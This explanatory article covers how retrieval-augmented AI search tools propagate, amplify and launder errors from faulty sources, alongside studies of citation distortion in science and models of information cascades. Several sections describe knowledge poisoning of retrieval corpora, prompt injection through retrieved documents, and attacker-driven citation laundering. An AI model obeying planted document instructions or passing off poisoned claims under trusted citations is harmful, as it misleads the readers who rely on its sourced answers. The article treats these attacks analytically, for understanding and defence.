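# How retrieval-augmented models pass on and launder errors from poisoned sources

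## How a retrieval-augmented model answers, and how a source's error can travel

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer a question using documents fetched for that question as well as what it learned in training. A model without retrieval can draw only on its training. That knowledge goes out of date and has gaps in specialised fields, which the model may fill with fluent but invented statements, called hallucinations. RAG gives the model relevant text before it answers. AI search tools such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews use RAG, as do many company chatbots that answer from internal files. Many of these systems attach citations so that readers can check statements against their sources.

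With this design, the accuracy of an answer depends less on the model alone and more on the documents it retrieves. When a document is wrong, the answer may be wrong too, and it may still include a citation. A similar problem has occurred in science, where the neurologist Steven Greenberg showed that repeated citation had turned a weak claim about a muscle disease into accepted fact.

### One question, step by step

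Suppose someone asks a search assistant how much water a dripping tap wastes in a year. The corpus, the body of documents the system can search, contains two relevant pages. (The pages and figures are invented.) One is a home-repair blog, whose author writes that nobody has measured it properly but a dripping tap might waste as much as 20,000 litres a year. The other is a national water agency's advice page, which urges households to fix dripping taps but gives no figure. Suppose the true figure for an ordinary drip is about 5,000 litres.

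Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into chunks. According to OpenAI's guide to a service that lets developers search their own files, the default chunk is 800 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and overlaps its neighbour by 400 tokens. The overlap helps keep a sentence with the text around it, but two passages more than 800 tokens apart never share a chunk. If the blog's author had put the warning at the top of a long page and the figure near the bottom, the chunk with the figure would not include the warning.

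An encoder, itself a trained model, then turns each chunk into an embedding. This is a vector, a list of numbers, and the encoder's training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. When the question arrives, the system embeds it as well and compares it with the chunks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text T for a question Q as

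S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for texts (they may be the same) and Sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. In a toy version with two dimensions, let the question be (0.6, 0.8), the blog's chunk (0.8, 0.6) and the agency's chunk (1, 0). The blog then scores 0.96 and the agency 0.6, which is plausible enough, since the blog's author talks about litres per year and the agency does not. Real embeddings are much longer; an older OpenAI search tool used 256 dimensions.

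The retriever, which does this scoring, keeps the k best chunks, called the top k. OpenAI's service returns up to 10 results by default and up to 50 on request.

OpenAI illustrates the scoring with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question, yet has a cosine similarity of 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares several words but scores only 28%. The score is useful because it measures closeness of meaning, but it doesn't measure truth, so a sentence that put the landing in July 1972 would presumably score about as well.

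Developers may also have the system rewrite the question as a clearer query, combine the semantic score with keyword matching, or drop chunks that score below a threshold. On the open web, a search engine does the ranking and also weighs signs of a site's standing. According to Google, a Gemini model determines whether a search would improve the answer, writes one or more queries, and composes a reply from the results, with annotations that link passages to web addresses.

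Next, the system pastes the top-ranked chunks into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the sources. OpenAI's sample code includes a file ID and file name with each chunk. The search results can also include a similarity score and details such as the author, but the sample code leaves these out of the prompt. With this format, the text from the blog and the agency looks alike, and only the file names and wording can indicate any difference in their standing.

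The model then produces its answer one token at a time, choosing each token based on the whole prompt, the answer so far, and what it learned in training. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, points out that answers paraphrase several sources at once and mix in the model's own knowledge, so many sentences have no single source to cite.

### What a citation marker records

Suppose the assistant answers that a dripping tap wastes 20,000 litres of water a year, and a small numbered link follows the sentence. The link is usually weaker evidence of where the claim came from than a writer's footnote would be, though it looks like one.

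OpenAI's *citation formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the usual way to have a model cite its sources. The developer gives each source an ID and prompts the model to write a marker, which is the ID inside a fixed pattern of characters, wherever a citation belongs. Ordinary software then finds the markers in the finished text and turns them into links. The model therefore generates each marker by the same process as the words around it. The guide's sample instructions include a rule against inventing IDs, which would be unnecessary if the markers were an automatic log of what the model had used.

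Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar design, in which the model outputs citations in a standard format and software parses them into a quoted passage and its location. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents supplied. This guarantee means that the cited passage exists, but the passage may not support the sentence that cites it, and the model may not have got the sentence from that passage.

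A model starts a citation by choosing an opening bracket as the next token. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) measure citing as the model's preference for that bracket over a full stop at the end of a statement. They argue that this choice can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer, so it need not depend on that process.

Some systems add citations after writing the answer. They may answer from memory and then search for pages that agree, or answer from retrieved documents and then run a second search for pages to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, observe that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations written along with the answer may reflect this, but are not guaranteed to.

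Researchers have tried to tie citation markers more closely to their sources. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a model with a separate set of citation tokens, and a training method that matches the model's internal state at each marker to the correct document. But the training target is the document that a sentence should cite, which may not be the text that influenced the model.

Wallat and colleagues distinguish citation correctness from citation faithfulness. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the model must also have based the statement on that document. If a model says Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, and then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

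A citation can be correct and faithful even when the statement it supports is false. If the assistant takes the figure of 20,000 litres from the blog and cites the blog for it, the citation has both properties, but the figure is still wrong by a factor of four.

### Poisoned documents, poisoned training and hidden instructions

A false figure can enter a corpus by accident, through a stale page, a misprint, a joke or an honest guess. It can also enter through knowledge poisoning, in which someone deliberately places false text in the corpus so that the retriever returns it and the answer changes. PoisonedRAG is the standard laboratory example.

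Corpus poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the text a developer uses to train a model. The effect of training-data poisoning is stored in the model's parameters, and removing it generally means changing the model. Corpus poisoning leaves the model unchanged and requires only write access to something the system reads, such as a wiki page, a website or a shared folder. The false text can take effect once the system indexes it. It stops being retrievable once someone finds and deletes it, though OpenAI warns that a removed file may still appear in search results for a while. If a developer later trains a model on the same page, it can do both kinds of damage.

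A retrieved document can also contain a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant for the model rather than a human reader. Sources do not consistently distinguish this from poisoning. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both false information and injected instructions, and its *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers text that works with or without an injection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates content planted before retrieval from instructions that act through the retrieved text, but it counts some planted instructions as poisoning because they are planted before retrieval.

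Injected instructions and false statements need different remedies. An injected instruction works when the model obeys text it should only read. A model that never obeyed instructions in documents would be immune to this, but it could still repeat the 20,000-litre figure, because RAG is designed to rely on relevant documents. Xu and colleagues likewise point out that detecting injections does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning. We are concerned here with false statements, whether planted or accidental.

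### What can happen to the error on the way

The simplest outcome is propagation, in which an error in a source reappears in the answer. Measuring even this takes some care, because an answer can repeat a claim without endorsing it. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) scores each text 0 or 1 on three questions: whether it contains the complete false claim (P), whether it explicitly rejects the claim (R) and whether it endorses it (E). The main measure is U = P × (1 − R), which equals 1 when the claim is present and not rejected. If the assistant answers that one repair blog puts the loss at 20,000 litres, then P = 1, R = 0 and E = 0, so U = 1. The answer does not endorse the figure, but a later reader or model can still pick it up. If the assistant quotes the figure in order to correct it, U = 0. Two studies can therefore report quite different propagation rates for the same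 answers, depending on whether they count presence, presence without rejection, or endorsement.

Amplification happens when documents that add no data on a claim make it look better supported. Suppose a dozen household-tips sites copy the blog's number, some of them in articles that a language model wrote. The retriever now returns five chunks that agree on 20,000 litres. They look like five sources, both in the model's input and to a reader who counts links, but they all repeat the blog's one guess.

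In transmutation, a hypothesis or hedged estimate becomes a stated fact merely by being restated. The blog's author wrote that nobody had measured the loss from a dripping tap and that it might reach 20,000 litres. The assistant states that a dripping tap wastes 20,000 litres. Although no one has tested the estimate in between, the assistant has dropped the hedge and presented a guess at the upper limit as the typical value.

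Laundering is the gain of a good provenance that the error never earned. It takes two forms, and one answer can show both.

Laundering by voice happens when a trusted voice restates the claim. On the blog, the figure sat among amateur advice and adverts, next to an admission of ignorance, and a sensible reader would have discounted it. In the assistant's answer, it appears in the same even prose as the many things the assistant gets right. This can happen with no citation or with an accurate citation to the blog, though a reader who follows the citation can find the context that the answer left out.

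Laundering by citation happens when the answer credits the claim to a trusted source. Here the numbered link leads to a relevant page from the water agency, a reputable source, but the page doesn't give the figure. This is a dead-end citation, meaning one to a document that does not contain the claim. The link misleads readers because the agency's name gives them a reason to believe the number. Only someone who opens the page and looks for the 20,000 litres will find it missing. Even checking the cited document can fail to reveal the error. If the agency's staff had copied the blog's figure into a leaflet and the answer cited that, the citation would be correct but the figure would still be wrong.

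Guo uses "citation laundering" for a narrower case, in which an attacker controls one document and wants a particular wrong answer. The model gives that answer and cites a trusted source that contains no evidence for it, although the attacker's document influenced the answer most. A reader can check everything except that influence from the output and the cited page. Testing the influence takes an experiment, such as deleting the attacker's document and measuring how the answer changes. Laundering in the broader sense needs no attacker, because a misplaced citation marker can cause it.

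MITRE's catalogue has entries close to both forms. *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* covers attackers who make a model's output look trustworthy, for example through its language. *Citations* lists wrong citations, invented citations, and correct citations to data that the attacker supplied.

Fixing one form of laundering may not fix the other. An assistant could keep every hedge but still credit the agency instead of the blog, or always link to the blog but still drop the "might".

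### What the evidence has to settle

A RAG system that reads wrong documents will give some wrong answers, as a person would, so showing only that errors pass through would be a modest finding. It is harder to establish whether RAG systems make an error look better supported, more certain or better sourced than it did in the original source, as chains of citation have done in science, and how often this happens outside the laboratory.

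Citation-network studies follow a claim through the papers that repeat it. They show the whole process among people, and a comparison with machines would have to trace the same process. Given their assumptions, theoretical models can show that copying alone is enough to produce false confidence. Laboratory attacks show what a planted document can do when the experimenter controls the corpus, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone plants one.

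Restatement tests use passages that differ in only one detail, such as a hedge or a source's name, and can identify which details change the model's answer. Attribution tests remove or alter a document and run the question again, which can show whether the answer depended on the cited source. A case from a live system proves that an error got through at least once. Measuring how often errors get through requires audits that put many questions to public tools, and the resulting figures hold only for those questions at that time.

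Whether a source's error does harm depends on how people respond to it, so researchers need to study readers to learn who opens a citation, who believes the answer, and whether the claim ends up in new documents that a retriever can find. Tests of defences measure how often a filter or check stops such errors, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of honest documents or citations it wrongly rejects.

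## How citation turned weak claims into accepted facts in science

A researcher can learn how a claim became accepted by collecting every paper that states it, noting what the authors cite in support, and following those citations back to see whether they reach any data. The result is a claim-specific citation network, in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to the cited paper. The network includes only citations about that claim, whereas ordinary citation counts include citations made for any reason.

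### A protein in muscle fibres

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped a claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

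He searched PubMed, the main index of the biomedical literature, and found 242 English-language papers that discussed β amyloid, its precursor protein or the precursor's messenger RNA in connection with the disease. The papers contained 675 citations on the point. He classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He separated papers with primary data (experiments on whether these molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle) from reviews, animal and cell studies, and everything else. A colleague checked his reading of 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

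Greenberg's central comparison covers ten papers with data on the claim. The four that supported it all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Greenberg faults the four papers for not counting the affected fibres and for using reagents that could not distinguish β amyloid from its precursor.

The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories reported on 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. In two more, the laboratory behind the supportive papers reported the precursor protein and its messenger RNA in regenerating fibres in every muscle disease used for comparison, which suggests that these molecules are not specific to inclusion body myositis.

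The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data and the six critical papers received 6%, or about 50 citations per supportive paper and two per critical paper. This is citation bias, in which authors cite evidence for a claim far more often than equally relevant evidence against it. The bias seems to have been against the critical findings, regardless of who reported them. The laboratory's own researchers never cited one of their critical papers, though they cited other data papers on β amyloid 104 times. Researchers who built animal and cell models of the disease also gave 31 of their 32 citations to primary data to the four supportive papers.

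Greenberg measured the papers' standing with the kind of algorithm search engines use to rank web pages. Roughly, a paper scores as an authority when the papers that cite it also cite other authorities. The top ten were the four supportive data papers, five model studies and a review, and all of them endorsed the claim. He then simulated a literature without the bias, in which every supportive statement also cited the critical papers of equivalent content available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

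In the simulation, leaving out the critical papers was enough to produce the one-sided ranking. This can't show that researchers would have doubted the claim if they had seen those papers cited, because the algorithm scores links, and adding links to a paper tends to raise its score whatever anyone thinks of it.

### How a few citations become thousands of paths

The best-known number from the study is 220,553, the count of citation paths supporting the claim. A path is any chain of citations that leads from one paper to another. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025), which later applied the same method to figures about farming, explains how to count these paths. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C.

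Suppose ten papers cite one review for a claim, and the review cites one paper with data. This creates 21 citation paths: ten from the papers to the review, one from the review to the data paper, and ten from the papers through the review to the data paper. If the ten papers had cited the data paper directly, there would be 11 paths, ten from those papers and one from the review. In both cases, the claim rests on a single source of data.

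The number of paths grows much faster with another layer of papers. If ten newer papers each cite all ten of the earlier ones, they add 100 citations. Each new citation creates three paths, which end at the earlier paper, the review and the data. The network then has 321 paths and 111 citations, but still only one source of data.

This is how support could grow so quickly in the muscle literature. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths increased 777-fold. By 2007 there were almost 350 supportive paths for every supportive citation. There were only 21 critical citations and 28 critical paths, because hardly anyone cited the few papers that mentioned the critical data. Nobody published a rebuttal of those data.

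A single review article with no data of its own lay on 63% of all the citation paths, compared with 2% for other papers picked at random. Four reviews by one research group accounted for 95%. Greenberg calls this amplification and points out that it is avoidable, since authors could cite only the primary data when they make a claim about experimental results.

However, the number of citation paths is better evidence of how heavily a literature depends on a few documents than of how many scientists were convinced. An author who cites one well-connected review creates hundreds of paths at once, perhaps without much thought. Someone can also believe a claim without ever citing it.

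The count also misses some dependence. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes authors who learn about an original paper from an intermediary and then cite only the original. In the example above, the literature with 11 paths appears to come from ten careful people who read the data, but all ten might have read only the review. Their citations would then be correct but unfaithful, like a model's citation to a page that merely agrees with what it learned in training.

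### How the meaning changed

Citation bias and amplification can happen even when every author describes the cited papers accurately. Greenberg also found citations that misstated what their sources had reported.

Greenberg uses the term "citation diversion" for citing a paper but changing its meaning. One group looked for β amyloid and its precursor in five patients. They found neither in three patients, and reported them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this work as confirming the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. Greenberg allows that people might disagree about whether a few fibres in two patients count as confirmation. But one of the three papers also cited the study as evidence that the precursor builds up in fibres containing vacuoles (small cavities). Three of the patients had such fibres, and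 none of those fibres contained the precursor.

The best example of transmutation concerns the order of events in the disease. β amyloid is a more plausible cause if it accumulates before anything else goes wrong in the muscle. One data paper suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before the vacuoles, although no one had done a new experiment in between. In total, 27 papers stated some version of this subclaim, with 37 supporting citations. Nine of the 37 were dead-end citations, to papers that contained no statement about the order of events.

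Back-door invention is the practice of citing abstracts as if they were full papers. Seven papers did this in 17 citations to 12 conference-style abstracts, for instance by leaving out of the reference the detail that identified a journal supplement. A full paper sets out methods and data that reviewers have examined, and an abstract doesn't. The claim that one form of β amyloid is more common in the muscle than another entered the literature this way, and other researchers then repeated it as fact. This is close to laundering by citation, since the claim acquires the standing of peer-reviewed work that nobody had published. In a related practice, title invention, a paper's title announces an experimental result although the paper reports no such experiment.

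Greenberg found the same habits in applications for public money. He used freedom-of-information law to request 27 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and received nine. Eight contained citation bias or some form of invention. Of 23 citations to primary data in the proposals, 20 were to supportive papers, two were diversions and one was to critical content. In one proposal, the applicants justified their focus on β amyloid by stating that its accumulation is an early event. They cited one paper that offered this only as a hypothesis and another that called it likely, partly based on the first. Nine proposals are too few to support a general rate, but they show that the claim's reputation helped fund more work on it.

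Weak claims can become accepted in this way without anyone being dishonest. Researchers tend to write again about something they found, but have little more to write when they find nothing. The researchers behind the critical papers later cited their own negative results only once. No review mentioned the critical data, so many researchers may never have heard of them. Building on the accepted view also made it easier to publish and win grants. Greenberg suggests that the literature may have been an information cascade, in which people copy earlier judgements without adding evidence of their own. Theorists have modelled such cascades mathematically.

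### The 40% and 70% irrigation figures

Greenberg showed that the claim that β amyloid injures muscle had unfounded authority, but he did no experiments to test whether it was true. Puy and colleagues traced the citations behind two numbers that appear in the opening lines of many papers on water, and then recalculated them. Those papers say that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of all the fresh water people withdraw.

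They assembled 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that contain one of the claims or that other authors cite as containing it. About 30% of the documents in each network are endpoints, where a chain of citations stops. Only about 1.5% of these endpoints provide data, roughly three documents for the food figure and 13 for the water figure, but the large number of endpoints gives the impression that many researchers have established the figures independently.

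According to Puy and colleagues, 40% of citation paths in the food network and 30% in the water network reach a dead end. For example, authors cited the United Nations' 2014 report on water and energy at least six times for the 40% claim, but the report does not contain it. Equal shares of paths end at documents that state the number without data or a citation. In total, 80% of paths for food and 60% for water lead to no data, and a further 11% lead to documents that the team could not obtain.

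The 60 to 80% may be too high because of how it was calculated. The paper describes its results as shares of paths, but the formula in its methods counts documents. It divides the number of documents from which some chain leads to a given kind of endpoint by the total number of documents in the network. A document whose citations lead both to a dead end and to an unsupported statement is therefore counted twice in the combined figure, even if a third citation leads to real data. The finding that so few endpoints hold any data doesn't depend on this formula.

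The most cited source for both numbers is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its figures on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and almost all are values carried over or filled in from earlier years. The earliest data source the team found for the 40% figure is a 1974 Russian book by L'vovich, who calculated that irrigated land would have to supply 40% of all grain by 2000. His figure was a forecast and covered only grain. Only one document in the network cites the book, though, so it probably did little to spread the number.

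Transmutation was common here too. One paper gave irrigation's share of food production as 40–45%, and a later one cited it for 40%. Others turned "up to 40%" or "approximately 70%" into exact values. Hedged claims became factual in 9% of citation paths, while in about 8% authors added a hedge that the cited source lacked. Puy and colleagues put the total at roughly one path in seven, though the two shares add up to nearer one in six. In all of Greenberg's examples, restatement moved a claim from hypothesis towards fact, but authors in this literature added hedges almost as often as they removed them.

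Several papers repeat the 70% figure for irrigation but misreport whether the source measured water withdrawals or consumption. Withdrawals include water that later drains back to rivers and aquifers, while consumption counts only water lost from the local system. If irrigation consumed 70% of the water, much less would be left for other users.

To check the numbers, the team repeated the calculations many times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Irrigated land's share of wheat and maize ranged from 18 to 50%, and was below 40% in four-fifths of the runs. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45 to 90%, and was between 70 and 85% in 95% of the runs. So the food figure looks too high, while the water figure is, if anything, on the low side. Most authors who wrote that irrigation takes 70% of fresh water had poor grounds for the exact number, but they were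 right that it takes the largest share. A reader who traces a citation to a dead end learns that the claim's support is missing, but needs other evidence to decide whether the claim is true.

### Partial reading and misread critics

Citation bias can be severe even when the totals look balanced. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined how reviews cited four randomised trials of whether changing or reducing dietary fat helps people who already have heart disease. Only one trial's results favoured the diets. Sixty-two reviews discussed the trials between 1969 and 1984, citing the favourable one 57 times and the other three 64 times in total, an average of about 21 each.

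The imbalance appears in individual reviews. Of the 28 that endorsed the diets, 23 cited only the favourable trial. Across all 62 reviews, nine cited all four trials. Someone who read the whole literature would have found both sides, but a doctor who read one supportive review would probably have learned of one trial and assumed it was all the evidence. In Greenberg's network, by contrast, the critical papers were rarely cited anywhere.

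Citing critiques of a claim more often doesn't necessarily correct the error. The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people change their behaviour, and in the original story work harder, because they know someone is studying them. It comes from factory studies in the 1920s and 1930s, but several researchers have argued that the original data don't show the effect. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, read 613 articles that cite three of these critiques. Of these articles, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. In 404, about two-thirds of the total, the critique was cited as if it supported the effect. Through this citation diversion, a published correction can add to the support for the error.

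The count is a little harsh on the critiques. Letrud and Hernes included articles whose authors only discussed how to keep the Hawthorne effect out of their own experiments. They also acknowledge that readers convinced by a critique would usually stop mentioning the effect, leaving no citation to count. The critiques may have changed many minds without changing the published record much.

Citation bias is far milder in most fields than in the muscle literature Greenberg studied, where the average supportive paper received more than 20 times as many citations as the average critical one. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that positive studies of this chemical, used in plastics, were about 1.5 times as likely to receive a citation as negative ones. A meta-analysis across several, mostly biomedical, fields gave a similar figure for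 statistically significant findings.

*Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water and childhood asthma* suggests, in its main analysis, that a study's stated conclusion affected how often others cited it, while the result in its underlying data did not. The conclusion and the data often disagreed. This would make sense if many people cite a paper after reading only its abstract, which usually states the conclusion.

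### How often citations misreport their sources

None of the claims in these network studies was chosen at random. Greenberg says he chose his claim because it mattered to patients' care, and Puy and colleagues chose numbers that guide policy. Leng set out to test a published accusation of selective citation, while Letrud and Hernes started from an idea they already considered a myth. Few people would read hundreds of papers to trace a claim they did not doubt. The networks are good evidence of how a weak claim can become accepted, but they can't be used to estimate how many accepted claims are weak. Studies that check citations without first choosing a suspicious claim are more useful for that estimate.

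Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers compared 32,074 quotations in medical texts with their sources. A quotation here is any statement that an author attributes to a cited work, verbatim or paraphrased. They estimate that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way.

Major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, made up 8.0% of quotations. One author made a claim about memory in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, but cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. Minor errors made up 7.8%, such as a reference to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another 5.3% were secondary quotations, in which an author credits a finding to a review or similar work that took it from another source. (These shares don't add up to 16.9% because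 they come from different subsets of the studies.) Amplification builds on secondary quotations, which many of the researchers who do these checks count as errors.

The error rate varies widely, and the meta-analysis predicts that a new study of the same kind would find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46%. Deciding whether a source supports a statement takes judgement, although raters agreed fairly well in the seven studies that reported their agreement. Some of the original studies gave only the number of references checked. Because papers often cite the same reference more than once, Baethge and Jergas cautiously estimated a larger number of quotations for those studies, which lowered the error rates of those studies.

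That adjustment explains why the error rate appears to have fallen. Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had put it at 25.4% in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). When they applied the new method to the old set of studies, the rate was 17.0%, almost the same as the current one. They found no sign that accuracy had improved since measurement began in the 1980s, and the more prestigious journals were only slightly better. They add that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI; *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found at least one untraceable reference in every 2025 conference proceeding it examined.

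These rates are a useful baseline for judging machine-written citations, because they show that human citations are far from perfect. They also help explain the long chains in the networks. If each citation has an 8% chance of a major error, and the errors are independent, a chain of three citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a chain of five has a 34% chance. Real errors are not independent, since authors copy them from one another, but the calculation shows how an ordinary error rate could leave many long chains with at least one major error.

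Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, looked for this loss by using a trained model to compare about 13 million citing sentences with the findings in the cited papers. The model scored each comparison from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. The researchers then matched about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same original. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary that had cited the original. That paper's score for fidelity to the original was 0.06 lower on average, and the less faithful the intermediary was, the less faithful the later paper tended to be. They call this the telephone effect, after the children's game.

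A difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale is small. The score is also not an error rate, because a citation that broadly summarizes a paper can score low and still be fair. And citing an intermediary doesn't prove that the author relied on it. The result is still valuable because the sample is very large and nobody chose it for its errors. It suggests that copying from intermediaries usually makes citations slightly less accurate. Dramatic failures like the β amyloid claim would then be extreme cases of a common and mostly mild problem.

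Even one lost detail can change what a source seems to show. Chen and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 about opioid use among hospital inpatients. Publications had cited it more than 600 times by 2017, but fewer than 20% of them acknowledged its crucial context. Without that context, the letter seemed to show that prescribing opioids carried little risk of addiction, and this misreading played a part in the opioid epidemic that followed.

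### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

An author can report a source accurately and still pass on its errors. A retraction marks a clinical trial as unreliable, so researchers can measure its effect on later work by removing it and seeing what changes.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for 1,330 retracted randomised trials in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question. They found 312 of the trials in 847 reviews. Many systematic reviews include meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials into a single estimate. The team exactly reproduced 3,902 of the affected meta-analyses, then reran each one without the retracted trials.

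The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, the result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. About four-fifths kept both their direction and their significance, so pooling several trials gave some protection. It gave less when there were few trials to pool, and in 5% of the affected meta-analyses every trial had been retracted.

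The median time from a trial's publication to its retraction was 21 months, and most of the reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers had no warning. But 38.3% appeared after at least one of the included trials had been retracted, when a check would have caught the problem. CRESS, a French research centre, describes a smaller study of 50 reviews in leading medical journals, 74% of which came out before the retraction. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. The uncorrected reviews remain in journals and databases, where a doctor or a retriever can find them as easily as before.

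Xu and colleagues also traced the most badly affected results into the guidelines doctors use to choose treatments. They selected 68 reviews in which removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of a result that was statistically significant before the removal, after it, or both. Evidence from these reviews appears in 157 guideline documents. These guidelines did not necessarily all give wrong advice, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. For example, one review of drugs against nausea after surgery compared droperidol with granisetron, and the result changed direction without the retracted trials. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that result.

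The same guideline also described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, and pointed to the large amount of clinical data and the meta-analyses that summarise it. The review's estimate of whether droperidol causes dizziness came from eight trials, all of which were retracted. Without them, the review has no evidence on the question.

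## Models of why a repeated claim gains weight

Greenberg suspected that the β amyloid literature was an information cascade. Economists have shown that such cascades can form even when people reason correctly, so careless copying is not the only possible explanation.

### When copying becomes rational

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, which is right with probability p and independent of everyone else's. Each also sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

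Suppose the people are writers deciding whether to accept a claim, and each makes a quick check that is right 70% of the time. The first writer has only this check to go on, so he follows it. The second can work out what the first writer's check showed. If the first writer accepted the claim and the second writer's own check is also favourable, the second accepts too. If the second check is unfavourable, the two checks cancel out and the second writer tosses a coin.

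Suppose the first two writers have accepted the claim, but the third writer's check goes against it. A check is favourable 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, so the first acceptance multiplies the odds on the claim by 7/3. The second acceptance is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. The second writer had an 85% chance of accepting the claim if it is true and a 65% chance if it is false, so this acceptance multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Together, the two acceptances put the odds at about 3 to 1. The third writer's unfavourable check lowers them to about 1.3 to 1, which still favours the claim, so the sensible choice is to accept it.

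The fourth writer knows that the third would have accepted the claim whatever the check showed, and so learns nothing from the third's choice. The fourth therefore accepts it too, as does everyone after. In this cascade, writers may keep checking the claim, but their checks no longer affect what anyone does.

If the claim is true, the first two writers start a cascade of acceptance with probability 0.595 and a cascade of rejection with probability 0.195. Otherwise they disagree, and the third writer is back where the first began. The probability that the group eventually settles on the right answer is

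p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is 0.753 when p = 0.7. The group settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, while a writer who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time. Watching the crowd therefore helps very little. If just eleven writers had shared their checks and followed the majority, they would have been right about 92% of the time. Cascades also start quickly, with only a 0.04% chance that ten writers go by without one.

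The crowd's choices contain no more evidence than the two acceptances that started the cascade, however large the crowd becomes. A rational onlooker who sees a million acceptances still puts the odds that the crowd is right at 3 to 1. Cascades are therefore fragile, and a published result slightly less reliable than one private check is enough to make the next writer rely on their own check again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if no signals become public, and 98% of the time if about ten do along the way.

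Belief in the β amyloid claim was much sturdier than the cascade model predicts, and survived several contrary papers. The model can explain how a group settles on an error, but not why the group is so confident in it. Researchers may have rarely seen the contrary evidence, or may have given the many supportive papers too much weight.

### When negative results go missing

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model what happens when contrary evidence goes unpublished. Researchers test a single claim repeatedly. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α, the false-positive rate, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β, the false-negative rate. Positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones, and the two publication rates affect the model only through their ratio.

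In the model by Nissen and colleagues, readers start with some belief in the claim and update it by Bayes' rule after each published result, unaware that other results are missing. Testing stops when belief rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. The community then either accepts the claim as fact, which the model calls "canonization", or rejects it.

Take α = 0.05 and β = 0.4. A positive result is then twelve times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 12. A negative result divides them by about 2.4. Imagine 200 tests of a false claim, of which 10 come out positive and 190 negative. If journals publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see 10 positive results and 19 negative ones. Although most of the published results are negative, a reader who started at even odds would end up at about 4,500 to 1 in favour of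 the claim. Someone who saw all 200 results would be practically certain that it was false. (In the model, testing would stop as soon as belief crossed a threshold.)

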